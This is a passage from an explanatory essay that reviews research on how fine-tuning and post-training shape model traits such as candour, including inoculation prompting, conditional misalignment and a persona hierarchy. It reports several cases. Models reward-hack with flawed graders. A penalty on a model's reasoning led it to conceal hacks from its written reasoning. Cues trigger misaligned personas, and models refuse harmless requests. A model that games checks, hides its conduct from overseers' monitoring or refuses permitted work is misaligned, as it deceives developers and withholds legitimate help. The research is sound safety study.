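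The programs can be short. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three pretrained models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or 545 characters of plain text) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and their largest programs did little better.

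A few hundred bytes can bring out most of a model's ability at a task, but the last few points of the score may require far more, so both sides could have evidence. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore made the target score part of their definition, and slow progress towards a very high score no longer counts against the hypothesis.

They also measured how ordinary post-training changes these lengths. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best maths score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference to the score. On this account, pretraining makes a high score possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach. Some of the effect may simply come from the training data for the maths test that the developers included in post-training. The measured lengths are upper limits, since nobody can prove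 that a shorter program doesn't exist.

"Superficial" can also refer to where in the network a change happens. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, counted knowledge as superficial if a model could gain it by retraining only its output layer, which turns the model's internal activity into probabilities for the next token. By that definition, maths reasoning is more than superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining this layer gives neither short programs nor high scores, and see no reason to restrict the term to what one layer can learn. The two definitions could therefore classify the same change differently.

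### Where a trait comes from and how well it holds

All of this work concerns how well models do tasks or how closely they imitate other models, and none of it measures whether a trait such as candour is a disposition. Program length measures how much information it takes to get a behaviour from a model, but not how many situations the behaviour will extend to or whether it will persist when a user argues against it.

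The character view also predicts short programs. If a model has already learned about candid advisers, training only has to single one out. Singling out a character with prior probability $P(c)$ takes about $-\log_2 P(c)$ bits, so a one-in-a-million character would take about 20 bits. The five candid examples discussed earlier provide about 17 bits of evidence, since they cut the odds of a flatterer relative to a candid adviser by a factor of 100,000. A few bytes could in principle select a character that affects every response the model gives, including its reports on failed tests.

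A long program, on the other hand, might produce a very shallow trait. It could store a million refusals word for word and still give no guidance on a new dangerous request. So a trait can be deep with little information in it, or shallow with a lot.

The size of the change may matter more for whether the disposition persists. If training needs very little information to select a candid character, it may also need very little to select a different one. Similarly, a few examples of secure code undid most of the misalignment in Betley and colleagues' model.

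Supporting the style view of a particular trait requires showing that training changed how the model expresses itself without changing its decisions. Training seems to have changed both in Maiya and colleagues' models, since the steroid refusals differed only in manner while the misaligned model's science answers got worse. One can't tell from the superficial alignment hypothesis which kind of change to expect for a new trait.

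### When decisions depend on style

A model's decision may depend on the style of the request. This can make it hard in practice to separate style from what the model decides, as the argument has done so far. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Style Breaks Safety*, using 36 models and seven collections of harmful requests. Some of the requests also specified a style for the answer, such as a list. Nearly all the models complied more often when such style patterns were present, even though the patterns have no bearing on whether a request is harmful.

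The effect tended to be larger in models that attended more to the style patterns relative to the rest of the request. Where the effect occurred, the style patterns also overlapped more with the model's instruction-tuning data. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on particular styles, which made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests in those styles. Training a model to write poems on request, even with only harmless prompts, may therefore weaken its refusals of harmful requests for poems.

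These models fail the test of relevance because their decisions change with something that should make no difference. Training on a manner of speaking changed their decisions, which is also a problem for the simplest version of the style view, in which post-training changes how a model speaks but not what it decides.

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues added 50 safety examples to the training set, rewritten to contain the same style patterns as the rest of the data. These examples show the model that a request for a poem can still deserve a refusal. Across three models and six style settings, this preserved safety better than the alternatives they tried. The benefit extended to styles that were absent from training. When harmful requests specified Shakespearean English, the rate of compliance fell by 34 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by about 50 in Qwen 2.5 3B. The models evidently learned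 something more general than a refusal tied to one format.

Researchers can also test whether refusal is superficial by examining how a model computes it. Several earlier studies found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the refusal behavior. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked whether this depends on the training method. They compared SFT, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and a form of preference training called ORPO. They applied each to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

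Fine-tuning on reasoning led to a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. Two models that refuse the same requests may therefore use different internal mechanisms, and the safety data alone don't determine which ones. Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusals that don't rely on a few fragile components, don't reduce the model's general ability, and can be corrected by developers with small, targeted edits. None of the three methods achieved all three goals.

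A behaviour can depend on a few components of a model without being superficial. Nguyen and colleagues review an earlier result that traces the safety behaviour of Llama models to 50 attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between positions in the text. Those heads might respond to real harm in every context, in which case the behaviour would pass the tests of new contexts and relevance. But anyone able to alter the model's internal activity would have only a few places to attack, so even a broad tendency to refuse could be easy to remove.

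### A verbal tic that spread

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is a clear case of a style that generalised. OpenAI first confirmed the habit in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar and staff began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

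The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the staff traced it to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", but did not ask for goblins. Nerdy responses were few but contained many of the goblin mentions, averaging about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for responses that mentioned the creatures. Presumably nobody intended this, but creature metaphors are one easy way to sound playful.

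Goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, but the absolute increases could still be very different. Suppose goblins were mentioned 78 times per 10,000 responses with the prompt and once per 10,000 without it. If training tripled both rates, it would add 156 mentions per 10,000 responses with the prompt and only two without it.

This pattern is roughly what we would expect if training had made the word more likely everywhere. A language model gives each next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a fixed amount $a$ to one token's score multiplies its odds by $e^a$ in every context, however common it was before. OpenAI doesn't report testing this explanation, but it would account for both the tic's spread and its continued concentration in Nerdy responses.

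Someone who holds the character view might instead say that the Assistant had become slightly nerdier in general. If so, its ordinary responses should also have become more playful, or more enthusiastic about philosophy and the scientific method, since the Nerdy prompt asked for those traits too. OpenAI tracked the creature words but gives no measurements of these other traits, so we can't tell from its evidence whether the broader change occurred.

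The creature words in later SFT data probably reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own responses as training examples, so a model that mentions goblins can learn from those responses to mention them more. OpenAI investigated further and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses from the comparison. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to curb mentions of goblins. The style had persisted beyond the prompt, personality and model in which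 it began, which made it more persistent than some traits that developers want.

### A penalty that changed the wording

A penalty in one of Google's training runs had nearly the opposite result. It changed what a model wrote about its conduct without improving the conduct. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

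*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The model came from a small training run that played no part in any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61% during training, while features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

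As a rough calculation, suppose the model began with 100 hacks and that hacks increased in proportion to the features associated with them. It would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 hacks at the start and about 80 of 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth. Hacking terms fell much more, which suggests that the model also said less about the hacks it still mentioned, or less about hacks it didn't carry out.

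Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring process could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout training. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change in wording. Google gives the case as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning.

A developer who judged this model only by its reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest. The model had learned a way of writing about its work that carried over from one problem to the next, but its actions hadn't become more honest. The penalty may not have caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, since models often find more shortcuts as reinforcement learning goes on. But it didn't prevent the rise, and it made the remaining hacks harder to see.

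## The case that models learn behaviour tied to training contexts

On the third view, fine-tuning can change what a model decides as well as how it sounds, but the change appears mainly when a prompt resembles the training prompts. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't rule this out, because a model that is candid only in chat can fit the five candid examples as well as one that is candid everywhere. Whether the coding agent admitted its four failed tests would then depend on how much its situation resembled a chat and which features of a chat the model had learned to respond to.

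### Accounting for a trait in the prompt

Developers can use this dependence on context deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for an unwanted trait, so that the model shows the trait less when the instruction is removed. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) with a toy dataset of short maths problems, in which they rewrote every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Trained on this data alone, GPT-4.1 showed both traits on ordinary chat prompts too.

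Tan and colleagues trained a model on problems with answers in capitalized Spanish, putting the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without that prompt, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the training prompt was "You always capitalize your responses" instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. Both models had trained on the same problems and answers, so the answers alone did not determine which trait would generalize.

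Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.001, for a loss of $-\log 0.001$, or about 6.9. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.01, and making Spanish more likely can barely reduce it further. The instruction doesn't mention the capitals, so they are still surprising, and the model learns them as a general habit.

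In support of this, Tan and colleagues found that the instruction has to account for the trait. They taught the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish, then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. The system prompt "You are Bob" suppressed the Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened the capitals somewhat, a side effect they could not explain.

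An inoculated trait may remain in the model. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in ordinary tests, but the misalignment could return under "You write secure code", a benign system prompt absent from training. They suggest that the model had learned to show the trait only when the context triggers it.

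### Misalignment behind a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for such triggers after using three methods that seem to remove emergent misalignment: mixing the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The other recipes were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to generic questions, and it did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. But when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, and when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were. It gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip instead, or asked about making a quick buck without mentioning the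 maritime industry. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question, so the 4.3% and 8.7% rates probably each come from only a handful of misaligned answers.

Training on insecure code had a much larger effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked them questions unrelated to programming, either with no system prompt or with one that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. When 20% of the data was insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under the coding-style prompt. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. Adding ordinary chat made the misalignment hard to detect without the coding-style prompt but did little to reduce it with the prompt. GPT-4o's rate with the prompt was only slightly higher,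 at 25.0%, when 90% of the data was insecure code.

They suggest that a model can fit the bad data in two ways, by changing its behaviour everywhere or by changing it only where a cue appears. In simplified form:

$$m(x) = u + c\,k(x)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's tendency to misbehave on prompt $x$, $u$ is the part that applies to every prompt, $c$ is the part that depends on the cue, and $k(x)$ is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 otherwise. The insecure-code examples all contain the cue, so they only require $u + c$ to be high. The chat examples lack the cue, so they require $u$ to be low. A model with a low $u$ and a high $c$ fits both sets, and adding more chat data does not favour a lower $c$.

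The formula leaves out that one network has to store both parts, so training on chat can also change $c$. This seems to have happened when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 chat examples. Only 0.41% of its answers under the coding-style prompt were misaligned. That was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, but good behaviour taught in chat had carried over almost completely to a coding format. The strongest version of the third view, that training in one context doesn't affect behaviour in others, therefore looks wrong even here. It isn't clear why training in sequence did so much better than mixing, because both the order and the proportions of the two kinds of data differed.

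A result from Dubiński and colleagues also weakens an argument for the character view. That argument relied on Betley and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code caused no broad misalignment when users had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with questions framed as class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, and GPT-4o only 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, the legitimate requests had made some of the misalignment depend on a cue instead of preventing it.

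### Which prompts act as cues

Conditional behaviour is harder to manage when developers can't guess the cues that trigger it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The biographical questions all asked for an unusual answer format, and in tests with that format the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data suppressed this in nine of ten training runs. But when the researchers used the same prompt at test time, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The instructions "Never adopt any unexpected characters" and "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the Hitler persona back in many cases. The rates varied greatly between runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar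 prompts could bring the persona back.

A prompt that forbids a behaviour may still trigger it because the model is responding to something that prompt shares with the training prompt, rather than to what it asks for. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for this shared element in the model's internal activity. They inoculated two sizes of Qwen2.5 against misalignment and then tried a wide range of system prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's activity just before it began to answer and measured its similarity to the average activity on the training examples.

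The more similar the internal activity, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Correlations with the similarity of the prompts' text were weaker, at 0.67 and 0.51. In a version of the capital-letters experiment, internal similarity correlated with the capitals at 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity had a weak negative correlation. Whether a prompt resembles the training context seems to depend on how the model represents it, so reading the prompts is an unreliable way to find the cues. Kwon and colleagues didn't alter the internal activity to see whether the behaviour changed, so similarity may only accompany the real cause.

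Marking the training context with an invented word doesn't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model trained on risky advice in a context marked by a quarantine token. Prompts that only resembled the marked ones, such as one telling the model it was in quarantine mode, still raised the rate of misalignment.

Some kinds of training produce less conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that described this behaviour. Under that prompt, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the effect further in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Reinforcement learning usually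 trains a model on its own responses, often with reasoning, so it may produce less conditional misalignment than these supervised experiments did.

### Whether good behaviour is conditional too

In all these cases, a model behaved well except when a cue triggered a bad trait. A developer who trains for candour has the opposite worry, that a good trait will appear only in the training context. The formula above applies to both. If the candid examples all have a recognisable kind of prompt, and the rest of the post-training data encourages pleasing the user, a model can fit all the data by being candid only on that kind of prompt.

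Good traits should cause less trouble, though. The chat data conflicted with the insecure code, because a helpful assistant wouldn't write such code, and this conflict encouraged the model to learn separate behaviour for each context. Candour about custard fits with most of what an assistant learns elsewhere. The starting model probably leans towards honesty already, so training has less to add.

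Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, measured the effect on wanted traits more directly. They built six datasets in which most responses showed a wanted trait together with an unwanted one, such as French with capitals, or technical terminology with harmful financial advice. Inoculating every example reduced the unwanted trait. But the models also showed less of the wanted trait without the inoculation prompt, which means the wanted trait had become partly tied to a prompt that never mentioned it.

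Their remedy was to train on a small set of clean examples, which showed only the wanted trait, under other system prompts. The clean examples made up 5% of the data and were repeated until they filled a quarter of training. The models then kept nearly as much of the wanted trait as models trained entirely on clean data. Repeating the same examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the change of prompt mattered as well as the repetition. A single neutral prompt preserved the wanted trait about as well as many varied ones did. Variety mainly reduced leakage of the unwanted trait. Most of the wanted traits in these experiments concerned language or presentation, and candour might behave differently.

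Training a model on good advice in one context can also make it give bad advice in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on advice that was right in its context, such as telling researchers to keep and share their data so that others could reproduce their results. When asked about data from users of a mobile app, the models gave misaligned answers 11.9–31.2% of the time, up from 0.2–2.4% before training. When the training advice was about selecting farm animals by sex and the test was about fairness between men and women, the share rose from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Scores on broad alignment tests hardly changed.

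Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, but adding good examples from the affected topic did. Bakman and colleagues deliberately wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Rewording the questions lowered the rates but left them well above their starting level. The models had learned to recommend keeping data when a question was similar enough to the training questions, whether or not keeping it was right, so they fail the test of relevance, though they pass a weak version of the test of new contexts.

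### How format governs deployed models

Commercial post-training data usually combines many datasets, each written for one purpose and often in its own format. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to select behaviours based on incidental features such as format. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The researchers then reworded a similar question in dozens of ways and asked each version 20 times.

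| Prompt | Replies that denied the sum |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | all 20 |
| Does 2+5=7? | all 20 |
| Is this true: 2+5=7? | all 20 |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | none |
| Is (2+5)=7? | none |
| 2+5=7? | none |

The model evidently knew the sum, and all the versions were the same question in substance. Something about the form of the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user, but Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in which forms did so.

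To find more failures like this, they built a search tool that combines prompt features, such as formal vocabulary or a mention of finance, and concentrates on the combinations that lead a model to misapply a behaviour. It found failures in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, apparently because it sounded like financial fraud. The search produced 75 prompts for each model and behaviour. When it targeted unwarranted refusals, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 refused every prompt, but Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 1%. These figures show how easily a search can find failures, but they are weak evidence of how often users encounter them. Most types of failure still occurred at rates of tens of percent after the researchers reworded the prompts, which suggests they were not one-off accidents.

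The companies don't publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released theirs. One of its datasets has about 11,000 prompts meant to make the model less sycophantic by teaching it to push back against users. Around 250 of them are questions about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correct the mistake. After training, the model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. The training had produced something like the fault-finder that fits the candour set, at least for questions in this format.

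Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining the model. It denied fewer true inventions when they removed the false-invention questions, and also when they added questions about true inventions with correct answers. It still rejected more than 90% of false inventions. Removing the rest of the push-back dataset also lowered the rate of wrong denials, so the data seems to have had a general effect as well as one tied to the question format.

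Neither scale nor later training reliably removed such habits. They appeared in Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others. Putting other text before the question weakened them. Even after ten examples in which it rejected something made up, the model was less likely to deny something true than it was with no earlier text. Murray and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the prompt less like the short questions in training. If a good habit such as candour also came from short, single questions, it might weaken in the same way when a coding agent's prompt contains thousands of words of files and test results.

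### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Some trained behaviours spread widely, and others stay close to where the model learned them. To explain the difference, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the default persona influences a model's behaviour in every context, while system prompts add local personas on top of it. On this account, training in a context that calls up something close to the default persona changes the default persona itself, so the behaviour spreads. Training in a context that calls up a very different persona mostly changes that local persona, so the behaviour stays there.

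In a small experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. Adding a system prompt that told it to refuse such requests reduced its acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%, while the original model stayed at 0% with the same prompt. A malicious system prompt raised the original model's acceptance rate to only 76.1%. These results suggested that each model's default tendency persisted despite contrary instructions.

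To measure how far a behaviour spreads, they trained models under one system prompt, $s_{\text{tr}}$, and tested them under many. Let $B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$ be how often the behaviour appears under prompt $s$. The narrowness of what the model learned is then

$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}; s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S_{\text{off}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\text{off}}} B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$$

where $S_{\text{off}}$ contains the other test prompts, except any that ask for the behaviour outright. For example, after Qwen3-4B had learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and in 39.4% on average under the others. Its narrowness was 56.0 − 39.4 = 16.6 points. When Zhao and colleagues trained the habit under more distinctive prompts instead, the average rates were 63.8% and 0.4%, for a narrowness of about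 63 points. A low value means that a behaviour is broad only if the model learned it in the first place, so the two rates matter as well as the difference.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each training prompt was from the default persona before any fine-tuning. They ran the model on 10,000 passages of web text under each prompt and averaged its internal activity at the last token before the response. This gives a vector $\mu_\ell(s)$ for each prompt $s$ and layer $\ell$. The distance from the vector for the default prompt, $s_\emptyset$, which has no added system message, is

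$$d(s, s_\emptyset) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\left[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_\emptyset)\big)\right]$$

where $L$ is a group of middle layers. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction.

Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, using two starting models, 15 system prompts and four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong answers and reward hacking. Prompts further from the default led to narrower behaviour. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged across the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's abstract mistakenly links narrowness to similarity. A correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers say that distance should be used to rank training prompts, not to forecast how far a behaviour will spread.

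They next looked for the two parts inside the trained models, using activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal activity with activity from another run. They replaced the trained model's activity with the original model's, one layer at a time, in one of two places. The first was the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn. The second was the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same whatever the system prompt. Patching the system prompt had the larger effect on narrow behaviours, while patching the assistant marker had the larger effect on broad ones. In a model that had learned reward hacking under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the assistant marker at a single layer lowered the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%. These results, which cover goblins and reward hacking, fit the idea of a shared part and a local part, but the location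 of a behaviour doesn't show that either part is a persona.

### Making a behaviour spread or stay put

If the default persona is shared, earlier training on it should affect how later behaviour spreads. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins, first with no system prompt and then under the distinctive prompts. After both stages, the model mentioned goblins in 68.0% of responses under other prompts. The first stage alone had produced a rate of 46.4%, so the second added about 22 points, although by itself it produced a rate of only 0.4%. Goblin training also reduced the narrowness of later sycophancy from 20.7 points to 7.4, even though the two behaviours have no obvious connection.

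In another version, the first stage trained the model to respond to web text under a given persona prompt just as it would with no system prompt. This brought the persona closer to the default without teaching any new behaviour. Narrowness then fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour. For reward hacking under a prompt describing a competitive person, it fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

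The details fit the theory less well. For a prompt describing a playful, nerdy mentor, this procedure removed nearly all the distance from the default, and reward hacking became completely general. But goblins remained mostly confined, and their narrowness fell only from 61.9 points to 51.3. If distance were the main cause, they should have spread too. As a control, Zhao and colleagues trained one unrelated persona to imitate another. This barely changed the mentor's distance, yet the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 26.0 points to 16.9, and that of reward hacking rose from 18.5 to 26.0. Some of the changes in the main experiment may therefore come from extra training of any kind, or from chance.

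The theory also suggests a way to confine a behaviour, which is to keep the default persona fixed while training under another prompt. Zhao and colleagues call this persona-preserving regularisation. A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that discourages certain changes:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\big)\right]$$

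The first term is the ordinary loss under the training prompt. In the second term, $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the model in training, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much their responses differ without a system prompt. The results for Qwen3-4B, trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, were as follows.

| Behaviour | Regulariser | Training prompt | Other prompts | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
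| Goblins | No | 56.0% | 39.4% | 16.6 |
| Goblins | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% | 56.5 |
| Reward hacking | No | 69.0% | 69.5% | −0.5 |
| Reward hacking | Yes | 74.2% | 10.7% | 63.5 |

The extra term applies only when there is no system prompt, but it also kept the behaviours from spreading to a range of personas it did not cover. This is probably the best evidence that those personas share something with the default.

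A similar penalty had a different effect in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks to any program that supplied its own meaningless test. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 42% to 55% of responses, depending on the system prompt. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2%, even under the training prompt, and the model kept most of the improvement in real accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model tried the exploit too rarely for training to reinforce it. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples demonstrate the behaviour directly, so the model learns it even with the penalty, which can only limit where the behaviour appears.

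### What the hierarchy would reconcile

On this account, the character view and the context view are each right about different training runs. Fine-tuning without a system prompt changes the default persona and therefore the model's general character, as in emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning under an inoculation prompt that describes an evil assistant presumably changes a persona far from the default, so the model misbehaves only when something evokes that persona. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that the behaviour returned under prompts that put the model in a similar internal state.

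If models tie behaviour to training contexts, candour that developers train with no system prompt, or with a generic one, should spread more widely than candour they train under a prompt about a blunt literary critic. Varying the questions wouldn't help much if the same distinctive system prompt came before all of them.

Personas seem to contribute to these results, which might otherwise be explained by distant prompts being easier for the model to recognise. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give risky financial advice under several fixed system prompts. When the prompt was an arbitrary session number, the resulting misalignment spread almost everywhere, with a narrowness of 8.2 points. The misalignment was more confined, with a narrowness of 39.3 points, when the prompt described an artificial being made by alchemy. The session number should be about as easy to recognise as this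 description, so the persona seems to have made some difference, though the comparison involves only a few prompts.

The main evidence is a correlation in two models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and none of the four behaviours resembles honesty or care for the user. Every context was also a fixed system prompt. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their account extends to contexts in the user's message, such as the fish in Dubiński and colleagues' questions or the odd phrasing in Murray and colleagues' sums, or to contexts that build up over a conversation. The coding agent's context builds up in this way, through its files, its tools and four tests it could not fix.

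## What invariance theory says about varied prompts and a constant trait

If a model can learn to be candid only when answering short chat questions, the obvious remedy is to train it on other kinds of prompt as well. Invariance theory gives the most exact account of when such variety should help. Its main idea is that a rule that holds across several different environments is more likely to hold in a new one.

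*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a classifier can do well in training by looking at the colour of the ground, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass differs between the countries, while the link between cows and their shape does not. A learner that knows where each photograph came from can use this difference to rule out grass as a cue. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation in this literature, pools all the photographs and minimises the average error, so it still relies on grass, which predicts cows very well in the pooled data.

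The same thing happens in a small numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues. $Y$ equals its cause $X_1$ plus some noise, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus a little more noise. $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself in both environments. The best prediction from $X_1$ and $X_2$ together gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. Ordinary training relies heavily on $X_2$ because it predicts $Y$ very well in both environments. In a new environment where something else sets $X_2$ to a million, its predictions are useless, but the rule based on $X_1$ alone works as well as before.

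### Invariant Risk Minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective, Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM):

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. The representation $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and the classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction, so $w \circ \Phi$ is the whole predictor. $R^e$ is the predictor's average loss in environment $e$, and $\bar{w}$ stands for any other classifier. Minimising the sum favours accurate predictions, while the constraint requires features for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. A representation that kept the colour of the ground would violate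 this constraint, because the best classifier would give grass more weight in one country than in the other.

For the usual loss functions, the constraint amounts to the following condition on any two environments $e$ and $e'$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

In words, a given set of features $h$ must go with the same average label $Y$ wherever it occurs. This is the invariance condition.

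The objective is hard to solve, since checking the constraint means finding the best classifier for every environment each time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

In this version, $\Phi$ outputs the prediction and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how quickly the loss in environment $e$ would change if every prediction were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when such scaling would not lower the loss. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight, and when it is 0 the objective is ordinary training.

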